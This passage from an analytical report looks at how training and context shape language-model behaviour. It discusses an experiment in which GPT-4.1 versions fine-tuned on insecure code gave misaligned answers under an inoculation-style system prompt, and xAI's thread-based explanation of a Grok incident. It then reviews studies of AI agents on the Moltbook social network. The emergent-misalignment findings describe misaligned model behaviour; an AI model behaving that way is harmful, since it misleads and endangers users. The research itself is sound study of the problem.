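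An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports the view that instructions alone weren't enough. They gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt worded almost the same as the lines about political correctness and tone. Unmodified GPT-4.1 didn't give misaligned answers to their questions, but versions fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt did, and they did so especially often compared with how they answered under the other harmless prompts. The same instruction can have different effects depending on what a model has learned.

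However, their questions didn't come with a hostile thread, and xAI's explanation depends on one. xAI could test the explanation by running the July version of Grok on hostile and neutral threads, each with and without the three lines. Running another company's model on the same threads with the same lines would show how much the result depended on Grok's training.

### AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with topical forums called submolts, nested comments and votes. It had more than two million registered agents when *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) described it. If a thread-like setting is enough to bring out habits learned from threads, those habits should be easy to see on Moltbook.

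*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,335 agents on Moltbook over the site's first month, January to February 2026. It grouped similar posts within each large submolt and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model identified at least one such group in 130 of 189 submolts (68.8%). *Form Without Function* (2026) also cites a study in which agents formed communities around shared themes without human intervention.

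Not all of these norms are social in the human sense. Posting commands for trading a digital token, written in a fixed machine-readable format, also counts as a clear norm, and these commands made up 57.2% of all posts. However, of 886 posts in which agents discussed the commands in submolts devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints.

The agents rarely conversed. They posted more than three million comments, but 65.6% of posts received none, and only 2.9% of the pairs that interacted commented on each other's posts. A Reddit-like layout evidently doesn't make agents converse as people do on Reddit. One reason may be that assistants learn mainly from single exchanges in post-training. Another may be that the software running the agents doesn't bring them back to a thread after they comment.

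Feng and colleagues also found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, and that their later posts matched their declared interests less closely. An upvote doesn't change a model's weights, so any response to it must come from the context, such as the agent's stored notes or new instructions from its owner. The pattern could have arisen without any response to votes. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so an agent's most upvoted post will often be an early one, with most of the agent's posts still to come.

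The agents' declared interests had little influence on what they wrote. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions would exceed, and only 5.83% of posts exceeded it when compared with their own agent's description. For comments, the figure was 11.03%.

The agents also had less conflict than people do online and tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges. Training is the more likely explanation, because developers train assistants to be polite and the agents stayed restrained in a setting where people often quarrel. Context may have had some influence too, since threads with early conflict were more likely to have conflict later. But some subjects provoke conflict throughout a thread, so this doesn't prove that one agent's hostility caused another's.

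*Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of Moltbook, urges caution in interpreting data from such a new and fast-growing site. Researchers could get clearer answers from a controlled copy of the site by showing one model the same messages both as a thread with names and votes and as a plain chat, then comparing its replies. Repeating this with a model pretrained without forum text would show whether the effect of the layout depends on having learned from threads.
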